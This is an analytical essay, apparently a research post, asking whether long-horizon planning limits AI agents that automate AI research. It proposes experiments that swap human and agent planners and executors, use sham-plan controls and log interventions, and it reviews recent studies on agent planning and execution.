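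Burtsev's threshold does not include task length. Agents that handled longer tasks would probably raise a, and they would raise χ if they needed fewer handovers to people. Better testing could also raise χ without extending any agent's horizon.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. It combines two feedback loops: progress in each field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the model. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But the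 simulation assumes the full automation of software research, so if difficulty with long tasks delays that step, the six years start later.

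## What evidence would show that long-horizon planning is the bottleneck?

Public evidence rarely separates planning from everything else an agent does, so forecasters have to guess how much long tasks matter. The claim that planning is the bottleneck also has to be precise enough to test. One such version is that if agents matched strong researchers at long-horizon planning, but got no better at anything else, they would finish far more research projects. Under this version, the lab's models would also improve faster than if agents had matched researchers in any other single ability, or if the lab had removed any other single limit.

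In the claim that long-horizon planning is the bottleneck, "planning" should mean only choosing and revising the steps towards a given goal. If it also included spotting false results and choosing worthwhile goals, almost any failure would count as a planning failure, and no experiment could refute the claim.

Agents could also finish more projects without speeding up the lab. If the lab has only enough chips for one large run a month to confirm results, tripling the number of finished projects may do little to improve its models.

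If the claim is true, agents' projects should show four things:

- Success falls as more decisions depend on earlier ones, even when each decision is easy by itself.
- A good plan from a person rescues agents that would otherwise fail.
- More compute or a better evaluator helps little if the agents plan as badly as before.
- As agents get better at planning, people step in less often, and the drop comes first at points where the plan changes.

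### Do agents fail because decisions depend on one another?

A good test of whether planning is the bottleneck would keep the number of steps the same and change how many depend on earlier results. Comparing short projects with long ones is less informative, because almost any theory predicts that agents fail more on long ones, where execution mistakes also add up. Suppose two projects each consist of 60 short training runs. In one, the agent can choose all 60 runs on the first day, while in the other it chooses ten at a time, and the right choice depends on the results of the last ten. Execution mistakes such as mistyped settings should be about equally common in both, so if agents did much worse on the second project, planning would be a likely reason. The agent should see a full table of earlier results in both projects, so that memory doesn't explain the difference.

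*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested planning without execution. It had 12 models write complete plans for some tasks and choose the next one to three actions in others already under way. An AI judge marked the answers. Every model did worse on complete plans. GPT-4o got 20% of the plans and 58% of the next actions right, but the newer GPT-5 got 75% and 77%. Even the best model got about a fifth of the next actions wrong, so the individual steps weren't as easy as the prediction requires.

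*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* is a cleaner test because it changed only the planning method, and looking ahead held up better on longer plans. But the task was to answer questions by following links in a database that was guaranteed to contain a route to the answer. A researcher has no such guarantee, and often can't look ahead without running the experiment.

OpenAI's success rates are evidence against the prediction because they vary much more between kinds of work than between the two task lengths it reported.

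### Swapping planners and executors

The most direct test is to have people and agents swap jobs. A lab could take a set of three-week research projects with clear goals, such as reaching the same benchmark score with 10% less compute. Either an agent or a person would plan each project, and either an agent or a person would carry out the plan. Someone who didn't know the combination would then judge whether the project had met its goal. These invented success rates show what different results would mean:

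| Who plans | Who carries out the plan | If planning is the bottleneck | If execution is the bottleneck | If agents need help with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Person | Agent | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Agent | Person | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| Person | Person | 65% | 65% | 65% |

If planning is the bottleneck, a human plan adds 40 points whoever carries it out, and human execution adds only five. If execution is the bottleneck, the two middle results swap places. In the last column, neither a good plan nor good execution helps much without the other, so a lab that improved only planning would gain little.

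The lab would need fairly few projects to detect a large effect. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, about 23 projects in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Telling 20% from 25% would take about 1,100 projects in each. The lab could therefore show that planning has a large effect without precisely measuring the small effect of execution.

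The planner has to stay involved throughout, because revising the plan is part of planning. After each batch of experiments, the executor would report the results, and the planner could keep, reorder or drop the remaining steps. The planner couldn't edit the code, since that would be execution. Human executors would have to follow even plans they thought were bad, and note where they wanted to depart from them. If they repaired an agent's plan, any improvement from their planning would look like better execution.

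Any written plan, good or bad, might help an agent. *DCAS* (2026) has a useful design for checking this in software repair. The same coding agent works with no plan, its own plan, or a plan from a stronger model. A lab could add a sham plan of the same length with no useful guidance.

The lab would also need to test agents on several kinds of project. Li and colleagues found that agents had different weak points when writing code for graphics chips than when developing models, so a result from one might not hold for the other.

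A version that needs fewer resources would save a copy of a project at a point where the agent and a researcher disagree about what to do next, then carry out both choices from there with the same remaining budget. In Anthropic's next-step study, the judge had to guess where Claude's suggestion would have led, whereas running both choices would show the result. Lim and colleagues suggest also using such paired runs to train agents, by comparing the results of continuing with those of switching strategy.

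### Why everyone has to test the same idea

If the human planners could choose what to investigate, they might do better by picking a more promising idea. The measured effect of planning would then include the effect of research judgement. In the invented example, the success rate with human plans might fall from 60% to 30% once everyone had to test the same idea. Planning would then explain only 10 of the 40 points that the human plans had seemed to add.

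It is harder to decide whether choosing a method is part of the idea or part of the plan. Lim and colleagues' instruction to switch had this problem because it also named the new method. A lab could give every planner the same list of methods, with descriptions. Planners would still decide which to try, in what order and when to give up, but a person couldn't outperform the agent just by knowing a method it had never considered.

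*Pando* (2026), a study of methods for interpreting AI models, includes an accidental test of whether planning is the bottleneck. Its researchers had an AI agent work on the problem for 25.5 hours and recorded everything they told it. After almost four hours, when the agent was making only small adjustments, they encouraged it to try radical approaches. The agent came up with a new approach by itself and started making progress again. It could find a better idea but hadn't decided to look for one, which is a failure of planning.

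Lim and colleagues' agent, by contrast, kept its strategy every time they asked it only to reconsider. Asking an agent to be radical is a stronger request than asking it to reconsider, and the agents had different tasks. With so few cases, the contrast is mainly a reason to repeat the test with both instructions.

### What existing experiments found

The study closest to the swap is *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used machine learning competitions. One agent wrote and ran code, and could ask an adviser what to try next. The researchers gave each role to either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and scored the results from 0 (the worst human entry) to 100 (the best).

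On 51 tasks, the stronger adviser raised the average score by 3 to 5 points, while the stronger implementer raised it by 28 to 31. This suggests that execution was the bottleneck. But both models are old, Qwen3-8B was such a poor programmer that good advice may not have been enough, and each attempt lasted at most an hour, which left little to plan.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to give better advice, rewarding it when a suggestion improved the implementer's score. Its advice became about as useful to Sonnet as advice from another copy of Sonnet. A lab can therefore improve the adviser without changing the implementer, as a test of the planning claim requires.

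They also tested sham advice on 22 easier tasks. Sonnet scored 69.7 alone, 75.0 with a sham adviser that only told it to keep improving its solution, and 80.1 with a real adviser. About half of the gain may therefore have come from being told not to stop. Without a sham condition, the whole gain would look like the result of good advice.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compared real plans with sham plans on retail service tasks. Real plans raised the success rate by an average of 7.2 percentage points across four models, a useful but modest gain. Sun and colleagues also found that improving plans before acting on them led to better results on 400 tool-use tasks for all three models they tested.

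*PEAR* (2025) tested many pairs of planner and executor on tasks that involve using software tools. Weak executors lowered performance considerably, but weak planners lowered it more, and a strong executor couldn't make up for a weak planner. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because calling a tool is easier than writing machine learning code. Whether planning or execution limits an agent may depend mostly on how hard the individual steps are.

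The individual steps in AI research are often hard. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 19 past improvements to the NanoGPT training record. For each one, the agent started from the previous record's code and tried to match the human speed-up. Without a description of the improvement, no agent recovered more than 20% of that speed-up on average. The best result with descriptions was 46%, from OpenAI's o3-mini when given pseudocode, a summary and a short paper explaining the change.

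The agent therefore achieved less than half of the speed-up even when it knew what to do. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single description than with none, apparently because it introduced bugs when it attempted complex changes.

The agents also struggled to build on their own work. On one improvement, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the speed-up when it started from human code, but only about 20% when it started from its own version of the previous record. On the next improvement, it recovered none of the speed-up. This happened even though the agent already had a good plan for each step.

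These were early-2025 models, and METR has since found that newer agents can speed up the contest's code using their own ideas. The descriptions included both the idea and the steps, so the study can't show which helped more. Zhao and colleagues' test would be well worth repeating with current agents and an extra condition that reveals the idea but leaves the agent to plan the work.

*MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave an agent ideas from published papers and successful competitors, and the agent still achieved, on average, only 3.5% of the human solutions' improvement. This result is just as dated, but it also suggests that agents can fail after people have supplied the direction.

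Lim and colleagues' evidence is more recent and more favourable to the planning claim. Before training began on the AIME mathematics problems, a reviewer told the agent to use most of its budget for reinforcement learning. The agent did so competently and left out a preparatory stage it found unnecessary. But it reached its best score early, then went back and forth between settings and repeated experiments listed as failures in its journal. The instruction to switch partway through a run worked better. A person's plan may therefore be most useful when the person keeps revising it.

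An agent may also fail to follow a good plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, models wrote plans for household chores in a text game. They followed the order of 37% to 50% of the plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. If the agent ignored the human plan in a swap experiment, the plan would seem not to help, so the lab would have to record how closely the agent followed it.

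In the same study, an AI judge's ratings barely predicted whether a plan would succeed, with a correlation of at most 0.18, so a lab can't just have a judge rate the plans. The rise in success from 48% to 92% in the same game came from a method that carried out several plans and kept the most promising result. Another method reached 96% with three retries, so extra attempts may explain much of the gain.

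None of these studies had people carry out an agent's plan, so half of the swap is missing. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) comes closest. In that study, skilled researchers carried out research ideas from both people and AI, but they did the detailed planning themselves, so it is a better test of judgement than of planning.

### Would more compute or better checking help as much?

For a fair comparison, the lab would also run the same projects with the agents' own plans, once with twice the compute and once with a better evaluator, which might repeat every promising result and test it on hidden data. If either change raised the success rate as much as human plans did, planning wouldn't be the bottleneck.

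Lim and colleagues' results match the prediction about compute, at least for the compute an agent uses to think. Their improved harness had the agent process 1.8 to 9.2 times as much text. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of that text. On AIME, roughly 14 million extra tokens (the word fragments that models process) produced only one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The results don't show what would happen if the agent could run more or larger experiments.

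Their results on evaluation are less favourable. Removing the evaluator agent, which diagnosed problems in the trained models, lowered the average score from 48.6% to 38.0%. Removing the experiment journal or the library of training advice lowered it by only about half as much. The agent followed none of the evaluator's suggestions about strategy, so the benefit came from better execution of its existing plan.

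*When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) found something similar in household tasks. Removing the part of the system that made high-level plans lowered the success rate by 3.8%, while removing the part that criticised the robot's work lowered it by 8.5%. Chores are very different from AI research, but a research agent needs a good critic more than a household robot does, because false results are harder to notice than mistakes in chores.

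### When do people have to step in?

A lab could also record every time a person intervenes in an agent's project, and why. Suppose that before an improvement in planning, people changed the plan ten times per hundred projects and corrected code eight times. If plan changes then fell to three and code corrections to seven, the prediction would be right. If they fell to nine and two, the agents would probably have become better at execution.

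*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) includes a complete record of what an agent and people each did in a project on neural network design. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. People wrote the brief, and when progress stalled they told the agent to try structural changes instead of adjusting settings. They also made it read its full research log at the start of each session, and eventually ended the project. The agent's need for redirection fits the claim that long-horizon planning is the bottleneck, but the log requirement compensated for poor memory.

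Counting interventions can mislead because some matter more than others. *Pando* reports that its agent received 22 inputs. Four restarted it after it ran out of context, and only three concerned the direction of the research, but the paper rates the suggestion to try radical approaches as the most consequential. A lab should therefore also estimate how much each intervention changed the result, ideally by letting a copy of the project continue without it.

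A test of planning also needs careful categories. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for research in materials science, separates local corrections from supplying missing information, steering the goal and stopping the work. These distinctions are sensible, but "goal steering" includes both changing priorities and redefining the goal, which a lab testing planning would have to record separately.

Surveys are even less precise. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of software developers listed an agent misunderstanding the task or going in the wrong direction among their main reasons for stepping in, and 54% listed a wrong or overcomplicated approach. The first reason doesn't necessarily indicate poor planning, since an agent that misunderstood its instructions may have planned well for the wrong task.

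People might also intervene less because they trust the agents more or have too many to watch. To check, the lab could have researchers review a random sample of projects afterwards and mark where someone should have stepped in.

### Which of a lab's records would help?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. They didn't design them to test the planning claim, but several would help:

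| Record | What it could show about planning | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still plan after agents have taken over the coding | Software misses thinking away from the screen, and people may plan because they enjoy it |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether researchers adopt agents' proposals without much change | Researchers may understate AI's role, and an adopted proposal may be a bad one |
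| What agents may do without approval | Whether agents can change an experiment or launch a large run themselves | Permission depends on trust and security as well as ability, and approval may be a formality |
| Defects in agents' work | Whether projects fail because of bad code or bad analysis | Reviewers miss some defects and disagree about others |
| Trials of agents, people and mixed teams | How much people add, and at which kinds of task | The result depends on the people's expertise and the rules for working together |
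| How the lab divides its compute | Whether agents are getting more compute for their work | The shares also change with efficiency and customer demand |

Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful alongside the log of interventions. If they spent most of their remaining hours revising agents' plans, planning would be a good candidate for the bottleneck. If they spent those hours checking results, better evaluation would probably help more.

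An activity can take a small share of time and still be important. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab could automate nearly all its research and still be held back by one activity that needs people, such as setting the direction. Automating that last activity might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measures of automation. Anthropic's automation index could have the same problem, because it measures the share of work AI does, not how much other work is waiting for a person.

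To find out whether better planning speeds up the whole lab, researchers would have to improve planning for some teams and not others. The lab could randomly assign teams to receive an improved planning agent, more chips, or better evaluators, then compare how much each group's work improved the next models. Teams share code and discoveries, so some of the benefit would spread to the other groups and make the differences look smaller. Outsiders couldn't run this test, and Sarma and colleagues found that labs don't systematically publish even basic figures, such as the compute they give to AI-directed experiments.

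### What would refute the claim?

| Prediction | Present evidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls as more decisions depend on earlier ones, even when each is easy | Mixed. Models write whole plans less well than they choose next actions, but the gap is small for GPT-5, and OpenAI's agents vary more by kind of work than by length | Agents do equally well on projects with the same number of steps, whether or not the steps depend on earlier results |
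| A good human plan rescues agents | Mixed. A change of strategy chosen by people added up to 17 points, but older agents given descriptions of known improvements recovered less than half of the speed-up | Human plans do little better than sham plans, while human execution rescues many projects |
| More compute or better evaluators help little by themselves | Mixed. Extra thinking added little on hard mathematics, but removing an evaluator cost more than 10 points | Either one raises success as much as a human plan does |
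| Interventions fall first where the plan changes | Untested. Detailed logs exist for a few projects, with no comparison before and after planning improved | Planning improves, but people still have to change agents' plans as often as before |
| Better planning speeds up the lab more than any other single improvement | Untested | Agents finish more projects but models improve no faster, or more chips or better evaluators help more |
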